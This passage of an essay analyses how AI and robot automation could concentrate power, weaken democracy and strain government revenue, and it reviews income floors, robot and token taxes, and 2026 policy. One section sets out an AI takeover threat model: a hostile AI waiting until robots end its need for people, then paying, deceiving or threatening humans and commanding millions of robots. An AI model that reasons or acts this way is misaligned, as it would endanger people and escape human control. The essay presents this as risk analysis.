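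AI alone would mainly reduce the need for educated workers. Capable robots could also replace factory workers, police and soldiers, which would leave a government with little practical reason to keep its citizens' support.

### Police and soldiers who can refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power and planned to storm the Russian parliament building. The elite unit they had chosen for the attack refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that nonviolent campaigns to bring down governments or drive out occupiers succeeded 53 per cent of the time between 1900 and 2006, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones. One reason is that soldiers and police are more likely to change sides when they face unarmed crowds.

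Human soldiers may refuse to shoot into a crowd that includes their relatives, but whether a robot obeys that order depends on its software and on who controls that software. A ruler with an automated army might therefore need only a few engineers to go along with a massacre, rather than the thousands of people a human army requires.

Human refusal to follow orders is not a reliable protection either. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government found other officers, and their soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly many more.

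People still do most police and military work. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot, but an officer was steering the robot. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024, yet that year it lowered its minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 because it needed more soldiers to hold its positions. Fully replacing soldiers would take machines that can search buildings, carry the wounded and mend equipment, which are close to the tasks robots do worst. Watching a square and dispersing a crowd take much less dexterity, so a government might be able to automate repression sooner than warfare.

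New weapons do not always favour rulers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes research on the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could have the best weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread.

Cheap drones could spread military power to more people, as iron weapons did. Von Knebel mentions a prediction that autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside government, which would give rulers a reason to keep the public content but also make terrorism and civil war easier. If the side with the most machines usually wins, however, robots will be more like bronze, and power will go to whoever owns the factories.

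### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the paper behind Whittlestone's essay, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. A company makes what its customers want because they have money to spend. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy, educated and reasonably satisfied. These reasons weaken as AI replaces people.

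Each loss can then lead to others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on influencing laws and public opinion, and friendlier laws help them earn still more. This could happen even if nobody wanted it, because a company that kept people in charge of every important decision might lose business to a faster rival, and a government might fear that doing so would leave its country behind its neighbours. Elections could continue while elected politicians had less and less control over anything important.

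People's political influence might not shrink in proportion to employment. If people did only a twentieth of all work, but that included repairing power lines, a strike by those few workers could still halt the economy. But people without essential jobs would have no such threat to make, and small groups of workers are easier to replace or buy off. In 1981, President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, while supervisors, military controllers and others who had not joined the strike kept many planes flying.

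The power to strike could pass to the owners of AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that leading AI companies could put pressure on a whole country by cutting off services that its economy had come to depend on. Carvalho also argues that capable AI and humanoid robots would end the mutual dependence between rich and poor, and that elites might then stop supporting public education and refuse to pay for a basic income. Carvalho presents this as a *tail risk*, an extreme but unlikely outcome.

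*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. But people who saw their influence disappearing could vote to restrict AI while their votes still counted, much as Americans have voted against local data centres. A recession could also cut off the money for new machines. An interruption would have to come fairly early to help much, though, because people would have less power to cause one each year.

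### Would every country become like an oil state?

Some governments already get much of their income without many workers. Rulers with oil can pay for an army without taxing their citizens, and Binder thinks full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Drago and Laine warn of an *intelligence curse*, in which governments and companies that earn their money from AI no longer gain anything by investing in people. Even if parents still wanted human teachers, for example, a government would have less reason to fund schools, because a better-educated population would not bring in more taxes.

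Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of it in the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies moved rich countries towards the Saudi figure, their governments would depend much less on ordinary taxpayers.

But oil money can lead to very different lives for citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

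Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* attributes such differences to the threats rulers faced. Oman's rulers risked serious rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and used welfare to win people over. If that is why Omanis did well, it is a bad sign for an automated country, because a ruler whose robots could defeat any rebellion would not need to buy loyalty. Drago and Laine add that a government could withdraw its generosity once the threat had passed.

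#### Does oil really prevent democracy?

Political scientists have disagreed about this for decades. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that comparing oil states with other countries can mislead, because the two groups also differ in history and culture. They instead followed each country over a long period to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no such tendency, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

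In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross examined the same data, which go back to 1800, and found that the effect had changed over time. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers and five times the rate of the largest producers.

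Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments took over the oil fields or negotiated much better terms, which gave rulers the income to cut taxes and reward supporters.

The same could be true of AI. If its profits stayed with private companies, governments would not become like oil states, though the companies might become too powerful to control. Taxing the profits heavily is the most obvious remedy for poverty, because governments could use the money to replace people's lost wages. But governments would then depend less on their people, which could make the people's loss of political power worse.

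The evidence is more reassuring for countries that are already democratic. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti compared 12 countries that found oil with combinations of similar countries that did not. Most of the countries that found oil became less democratic in the long run, but those with strong democracies before the discovery did not. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) likewise found evidence of a resource curse in 100 developing countries when they ignored each country's existing institutions. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, found that politics in Guyana, which recently discovered a great deal of oil, had not changed as the theory predicts.

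Norway is the best-known success. It had been a stable democracy with little corruption since 1905, long before it found oil. Its government saved its oil money in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. But most Norwegian adults still work, their taxes supply much of the government's income, and young Norwegians serve in the army. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can cope with a lot of oil money, but its government has always depended on its people.

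Researchers agree more about oil's effect on dictatorships. Ross (2015) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil makes them last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus on whether the resource curse exists, but they too find substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. AI might stabilise it more strongly, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

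Automation might therefore do more to keep existing dictators in power than to overthrow established democracies. That would still affect most of humanity. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, estimates that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024.

Many people who lost political power might still live quite well. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, found that major resource discoveries raised incomes and education and reduced infant deaths, but weakened democratic institutions. If the same happened permanently and on a much larger scale, people would lose political control without mass death.

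### Could one country dominate the rest?

Automation could also change the balance of power between countries. Binder points out that if an automated economy doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival. An automated country wouldn't need workers to make its weapons, so even a small one could have more firepower than a much larger country that had not automated.

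The lead would probably be smaller at first, because electricity supply in Binder's model takes four years to double the first time and two years the second. Six years after the leader began, it would have four times its original supply, while a rival that started two years later would have twice its own, so the leader would be ahead by a factor of two. A small country would also have to catch up before it could dominate anyone. If it started with a tenth of its rival's industry, it would need more than three extra doublings to draw level.

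Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether producing twice as much as a rival could be worth 30 years of technological progress. An economy that grows by 2.3 per cent a year takes about 30 years to double, but having twice as many of today's tanks is not the same as having tanks from 30 years ahead. The leader would gain that technological advantage only if it also used its extra machines for research and testing.

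The podcast also discusses whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in the industrial race, and could win it even after losing the race to AGI. They can build power lines and factories despite local objections, and hold down consumption to leave more for investment. Von Knebel adds that AI could help them with central planning, since Soviet planners never managed to process enough information to run their economy well.

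#### Nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons is dangerous to attack, even for a rival that produces far more. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, but its few dozen warheads make an invasion extremely dangerous. To make attacking a nuclear power safe, defences would have to be almost perfect. If they stopped 99 per cent of 300 warheads, three would still get through.

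A large enough industrial lead might weaken this protection. Huge numbers of interceptors could stop more missiles, and fleets of underwater drones might find the submarines that carry them. The weaker country could respond by building more warheads. It might also attack before its weapons became useless, so the danger could be greater while one side was gaining dominance than after it had succeeded.

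Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest either rely on allies or have no nuclear protection. Nuclear weapons are also of little use against economic pressure. A country that made most of the world's robots could demand political concessions in return for spare parts, and few governments would start a nuclear war over that.

#### Shared supply chains

No country could automate its economy quickly without help from others. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. China's dominance in robot parts gives it similar leverage. In 2025 its export controls left Ford so short of magnets that the company closed a car plant in Chicago for about a week.

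This dependence would let rivals slow down a country that was pulling ahead, but the leverage would not last. A country with capable robots could use them to build the factories it lacked, and threats to cut off its supplies would give it a reason to start early. Rivals would therefore have the most leverage at the beginning, before they could be sure they needed it.

### An AI that no longer needs people

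In the scenarios so far, someone still controls the machines. In the worst case, AI systems would pursue goals that conflict with people's and act against people to achieve them. Robots could remove one of the main reasons for an AI not to do this, its need for human labour, though they would not give it such goals.

Today's AI would not keep running for long without people. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, unexpected problems, mostly hardware faults, stopped the work 419 times in 54 days. Technicians have to replace broken parts, other people keep the power on, and thousands of specialised companies help make new chips. An AI that killed or disabled most people would therefore soon stop running too. If it understood this and had the goal of continuing to run, it would have a strong reason to wait.

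Full automation would end that dependence. Forethought notes that many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity involve it controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion could bring that danger sooner. A hostile AI wouldn't have to build this infrastructure in secret, because companies would build it for profit.

The AI would need only enough robots to keep some mines, power stations, chip plants and robot factories running, which is far fewer than it would take to replace the world's workforce. Repairs might be the last work it needed people for, since they are so hard to automate. Even without robots, it could get people to help by paying, deceiving or threatening them. But unlike robots under the AI's control, those people might work out what they were helping with and stop.

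Robots would also give the AI more ways to cause harm. If one company's AI model controlled ten million robots, a single hostile instruction could reach all of them. Ten million human workers, by contrast, are very unlikely to turn on their employers at the same time.

AI's dependence on people is only a partial protection, even now. It would not stop an AI that didn't care about its own survival or had misjudged its chances of surviving without people. It also does not stop people from using AI to kill other people.

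### Votes, property and pensions

Losing a job doesn't take away anyone's right to vote. In the 2020 American election, 76 per cent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. Most of the older group had stopped working, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. An unemployed majority could also use its votes to protect its income.

But retired people have allies among workers, who support pensions because they expect to retire one day and don't want to pay for their parents in the meantime. Working judges, officials and police officers also enforce retired people's rights. In a fully automated country, voters would have no allies whose work the government needed. Their votes would count only as long as the people who controlled the machines accepted the result.

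Leaders might well keep accepting election results even once people's labour is no longer needed. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, suggests that power comes from violence and coordination, so people have a say when they have weapons and can act together. But Borretti acknowledges that priests, who neither fought nor worked, held power because other people believed in their authority. A president with a robot army might likewise leave office after losing an election because he thought it was right. The danger is that a single president who thought otherwise could use the army to stay in power.

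Even governments that still need their people often abandon democracy. Von Knebel cites research in which only about a fifth of democracies that began to slide towards autocracy avoided a breakdown.

Property could protect people in a similar way. Someone with shares in a robot company would have an income without working and could use it to support a political party or pay a lawyer. But many people own no shares, and ownership also depends on someone enforcing it. Carvalho compares people replaced by AI to Japan's samurai, hereditary warriors whom the state paid regularly. Japan introduced a conscript army in 1873, so it no longer needed them to fight. Three years later the government replaced the payments with bonds, which were worth much less to most of them. Some rebelled in 1877, and the new army defeated them. Many other samurai did well as officials, teachers and businessmen, but full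 automation might leave people no such careers.

Privileges can also last long after their original purpose has gone. British nobles once supplied the king with soldiers, and most hereditary peers kept their seats in Parliament until 1999. Supporting people would also become easier, because if production grew tenfold, a tenth of it would be enough to give everyone today's average income. Most rulers could afford this, though those who feared a rival might still object because their country would grow slightly more slowly than one that reinvested everything.

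Lawmakers and engineers could also design institutions that rely less on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. For example, robot forces could be built to act against citizens only if a court and the parliament had each approved the order with a separate digital key. Independent inspectors could check the software for hidden code that makes the robots obey a particular person or group. Such machines might protect people better than human soldiers, who sometimes obey terrible orders. But citizens would have to secure these rules while the government still needed them to build and pay for the robots and to serve in the army, because afterwards any new limit on the robots would need the consent of whoever already commanded them.

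## What could governments do, and would it be enough?

Governments could act against each of the failures that might turn automation into a catastrophe, but no single measure addresses them all. A monthly payment replaces lost wages but doesn't give people more influence over the owners of the machines. A tax on robots may slow layoffs, but it doesn't provide an income to people who have already lost their jobs.

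| Failure | Possible responses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their income | Cash payments, longer unemployment benefits, retraining | Cash needs lasting revenue, and retraining needs jobs to train for |
| Companies automate too fast | A tax on each automated task, licensing, union agreements | Production can move to countries without such limits |
| Tax revenue shrinks | Taxes on consumption, AI use or profits | Companies can move profits, and sometimes machines, abroad |
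| A few people own the machines | Public wealth funds, shares for every citizen | Politicians can divert the money, and people can sell their shares |
| People lose political influence | Wide ownership, legal limits on robot police and armies | Citizens have to win these while the government still needs them |

### How much would an income floor cost?

American output is roughly $90,000 per person a year. Paying every resident $18,000 a year, children included, would take a fifth of that. American taxes already take about a quarter of national income, so the total would rise to about 45 per cent, close to what Denmark collects now. If output grew while the population and the payment stayed the same, the floor would take a smaller share:

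| Yearly payment per person | Share of output today | After output doubles | After it doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 13% | 7% | 3% |
| $18,000 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| $45,000 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

The difficult years would come before output first doubled. Office workers could lose their wages to AI while robots were still too scarce to raise production much, and the government would have to pay for the income floor out of roughly today's output. The payment's share of output would fall only if the payment stayed fixed. If voters wanted it to keep up with average income, it would stay at a fifth of output. $18,000 would also buy less than it does now if housing and energy became more expensive.

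Money is even less of an obstacle to preventing extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day. Paying everyone on Earth $3 a day would take about 5 per cent of world output, after adjusting for differences in prices, and half that share once output doubled. But the total would be many times what rich countries now give in aid.

### What cash payments do

Eva Vivalt and colleagues tested payments of $1,000 a month in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). They randomly chose 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive the money for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Those who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the others, and their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower. They felt less stressed in the first year, but that benefit faded, and their physical health did not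 improve.

Working less is a real cost while the economy needs people's labour. It would matter much less if robots were doing the work.

Cash payments have had larger effects in poorer places. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households in Kenya. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), they estimate that each dollar raised local income by about $2.50, because recipients spent the money at their neighbours' businesses. Prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent. A later study of the same programme found that the payments cut infant deaths by nearly half.

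Foreign donors paid for the Kenyan programme, so it doesn't show what happens when a country must fund the payments by taxing its own citizens. Most people in both countries also kept working. No trial has tested a society in which nearly everyone lives on payments, and none could test whether a government would keep paying for decades.

### What retraining does

Many of the recent bills in Congress would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The evidence for ordinary retraining is weak. In a large national experiment, the US government offered funding for training to randomly chosen jobseekers, including people who had been laid off. After 30 months, they were earning no more than jobseekers who had received only advice and help with their search.

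Programmes that prepare people for particular jobs in growing industries do better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by roughly 12 to 34 per cent. But the programmes screened their applicants carefully and worked with employers who were short of staff. A government that tried to retrain millions of people at once could not be so selective, and it would struggle to find enough employers who were hiring.

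Retraining is therefore most useful in the years before robots can do most physical work.

### Why a basic income wouldn't slow automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies in their model, in which companies lay off workers who are also one another's customers. The table below applies their formulas to the earlier example, with ten competing companies. Automating a task saves a company 0.7 before the cost of integrating the machine. It also costs the industry 0.35 in lost sales, of which the company that automates bears only 0.035.

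| Policy | Tasks companies automate | Share that would maximise their joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Companies give workers all their profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Retraining that lets displaced workers recover 75% of their pay | 68.8% | 57.5% |
| Agreement between five of the ten companies | 52.5% (members only) | 35% |
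| Tax of 0.315 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises each company's sales by the same amount no matter how many workers the company replaces. Automating one more task still saves the company 0.7 and loses it 0.035, so it makes the same decision as before. But payments that go only to displaced workers make up for some of the spending lost to layoffs. Like successful retraining, this narrows the gap between what companies do and what would be best for them as a group.

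A tax on profits also doesn't change how much a company chooses to automate. If the government takes half of a company's profit, the choice that earns the most before tax still earns the most after it. Sharing profits with workers helps a little, because they spend some of the money in the industry, but most of that spending goes to rival companies. If five of the ten companies made an agreement, they would take account of only half of the lost sales, so they would still automate too much even if they all kept to it.

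The tax of 0.315 works because it charges each company for the lost sales that its rivals would otherwise bear. It doesn't have to be exact, because the profit lost to excessive automation grows with the square of the gap between the two rates. A tax half that size would remove three-quarters of the loss.

#### How far to trust this result

The tax in this example is slightly more than the 0.3 that the machine itself costs, so it would roughly double the price of automating a task. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, 2023) uses evidence on how robots had affected wages to estimate that the best robot tax for the United States would be only about 1 to 4 per cent. The two results don't contradict each other, because the second tax is meant to reduce inequality and leaves out the loss of customers. The size of the best tax depends heavily on which harms a model includes.

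The right tax in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model also depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they recover three-quarters of their pay, the tax falls from 0.315 to about 0.11. If they recover all of it, the tax should be zero. If their new jobs pay more than the old ones, the government should subsidise automation. The case for the tax is also weaker if owners spend their profits or the central bank keeps total spending up.

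Collecting the tax would be hard. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, audits and records of what companies buy. Those could show that a warehouse had replaced 100 people with robots. But a warehouse that used robots from the start would have no record of replacing anyone, although it might take business from one that employed people.

### Taxes that cross borders

Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, criticize lawmakers for debating which tax to introduce before deciding what it should achieve. Aims such as slowing automation and raising money can conflict, because the more a tax slows automation, the less money it raises.

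Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, mainly want to protect government revenue. About three-quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so they would shift taxation towards consumption. They oppose taxing robots or computing power for now because it would discourage investment. They compare such taxes to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, also prefers general consumption taxes to new taxes on AI.

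Companies could avoid each of the main alternatives in a different way:

- **Robot taxes** charge a company for owning or operating robots. It could put the robots in a foreign factory and import the goods.
- **Computing taxes** charge for chips or calculations. A company could use a data centre abroad. Irwin and colleagues add that if engineers made a model twice as efficient, the tax would halve even though the model replaced as many people as before.
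- **Token taxes** charge for AI where customers use it. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies already bill by the token. Moving the data centre would not help, but a company could run a freely available model on its own computers, or an AI company could report fewer tokens than it sold.
- **Profit taxes** are the easiest to avoid without moving any machines. A company can transfer its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then pay that subsidiary to use them.

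Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud companies count tokens independently to prevent cheating on token taxes. If that failed, the tax office could charge a standard amount for each type of model. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet do either reliably. A robot that runs its AI on its own chips would be even harder to tax this way, because no one bills for its tokens.

Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt sales of AI between businesses from a token tax. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would then not pay it, so the tax could raise revenue without slowing layoffs.

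Large countries might also block such taxes. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs on their exports. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together could resist that pressure better than one country alone. A country that taxed its own robots could also charge importers for goods made by robots abroad, as the European Union has begun to charge them for the carbon released in making steel and cement. But inspectors would find it harder to work out how many jobs a foreign factory had automated than how much coal it had burned.

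Consumption taxes can raise little in an industrial explosion if owners reinvest most of what they produce. If they reinvest 80 out of every 100, people consume only 20, and a 25 per cent tax on consumption raises 5. Korinek and Lockwood foresee a similar problem if AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of what they earn. They suggest that governments might then have to tax the build-up of machines and other resources directly.

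### Public funds and shared ownership

A government could also own part of the companies that profit from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has planned a one-time tax that would give the American public half the shares in leading AI companies, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*. A public fund like Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend, would hold the shares.

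Shares have two advantages over a yearly tax. A shareholder has a claim on a company's profits even if the company books them abroad. And, as Korinek and Lockwood point out, the public's return would grow automatically if AI transformed the economy and stay small if it didn't.

To support everyone, a government investment fund would have to own a large part of the economy, or its investments would have to rise enormously in value. If a fund could pay out 4 per cent of its value each year, it would need about $153 trillion to give 340 million Americans $18,000 each. That is roughly twice the value of all the companies on American stock markets at today's share prices. Norway's fund could pay about $9,000 per citizen a year if the government distributed 3 per cent of it.

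Alaska's experience also shows how easily politicians can reduce the payments. In 2016, during a budget shortfall, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. A fund run by the government could also make rulers less dependent on taxpayers, as oil revenue does.

Giving the shares directly to citizens would avoid both problems, but people could then sell them. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to buy shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed money, and a small group of investors ended up with much of Russian industry. A law could let people collect the income from their shares in robot companies but forbid them to sell the shares. They would still need courts willing to enforce their rights.

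### Slowing automation down

Workers can slow automation themselves while employers still need them. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike and closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. The contract they won a few months later bars fully automated equipment. An accountant could not put the same pressure on an employer that already uses AI for most of her work.

Governments can slow the adoption of machines by requiring licences to operate them. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up the driverless taxi business the following year. But regulators suspended the permits for safety reasons, and in most places they would need new laws to deny a safe machine a licence because it would eliminate jobs.

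Slowing automation also harms people. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, and banning driverless cars that were safer than human drivers would lead to more deaths. Ageing countries may run short of workers. Japan's working-age population has fallen from about 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million now, while the number of old people who need care has risen. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power would slow innovation and make America less competitive. If a rival's economy doubled every year, even a short delay could also create a military danger.

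China is trying to get some of the benefits of delay with fewer of the drawbacks. In October 2026 its State Council told officials to put AI first into dangerous work and industries that are short of workers. Officials are also to manage how widely and quickly companies use AI in industries that employ many people, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. This would put machines where they displace the fewest people, but it may be hard to sustain if factories in other countries automate faster and take China's customers.

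#### Using anger over lost jobs to ban advanced AI

*Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper by Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, proposes turning anger over job losses into support for an international ban on advanced AI research. Their main aim is to prevent AI from causing human extinction. They argue that job losses affect many more people than AI accidents do and are harder to dismiss as a technical fault. Unions could also organise across borders better than the small groups that now campaign on AI safety.

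The strategy works best if jobs disappear quickly, because people who lose them slowly may blame themselves or accept small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might have to oppose measures that reduce the harm, such as a basic income. They admit that allowing such harm is ethically dubious. It could also bring authoritarians to power, increase the risk of war or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. And if the public learned that campaigners had welcomed the layoffs, it would have little reason to trust them.

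Evidence from past job losses adds to these doubts. European workers who feared automation turned more to the radical right than to the left, and workers who had lost routine jobs often stopped voting. So far AI seems to reduce hiring more than it causes layoffs, and this slow pattern is the least likely to start a mass movement. Governments can restrict dangerous AI without first letting people become poor, and a population with a secure income may be better able to organise.

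### What governments had done by late 2026

American state laws mostly require disclosure. In 2025, New York began asking employers whether AI was a reason for mass layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that a year later no employer had said yes. Yet employers across the country publicly blamed AI for more than 140,000 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026. Either very few of those cuts were in New York, or employers are giving investors a reason for layoffs that they don't give the state.

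Connecticut's disclosure law took effect in October 2026. California passed one in September that takes effect in 2027. It adds technological displacement to an existing law that requires employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). California also restricted the use of AI to dismiss or monitor workers (Dent, *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*, 2026). These laws may help governments see a problem sooner, but they don't replace lost wages.

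China's guidelines cover more. Their 18 tasks include training, better social security for people without steady jobs, and an early-warning system for employment risks, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by early December. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley want employers to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would let people draw unemployment benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent, up from the current maximum of 26 weeks (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Senator Mark Kelly proposes taxing the largest technology companies' AI and digital advertising to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen.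 Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*).

Representative Casar's bill would tax large AI companies on their AI revenue or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The money would fund new jobs in areas such as housebuilding and child care, and the tax rate would rise with unemployment. Public jobs could give people some of the purpose that cash alone doesn't, at least until robots could do those jobs too.

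Wyden's and Casar's bills both rely on the unemployment rate, which may be a poor warning sign. It was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, less than half Wyden's threshold, and it may hardly move if companies stop hiring young people instead of dismissing older ones. A trigger based on total wages as a share of national income would detect that decline in hiring better. People who have never had a job also usually can't claim unemployment benefits.

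Lawmakers have many other options. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on everything from data centres to layoffs, and cites a poll in which 64 per cent of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. But the American proposals would spend the money on Americans, so a garment worker in Bangladesh whose factory lost its orders to robots in Ohio would get nothing.
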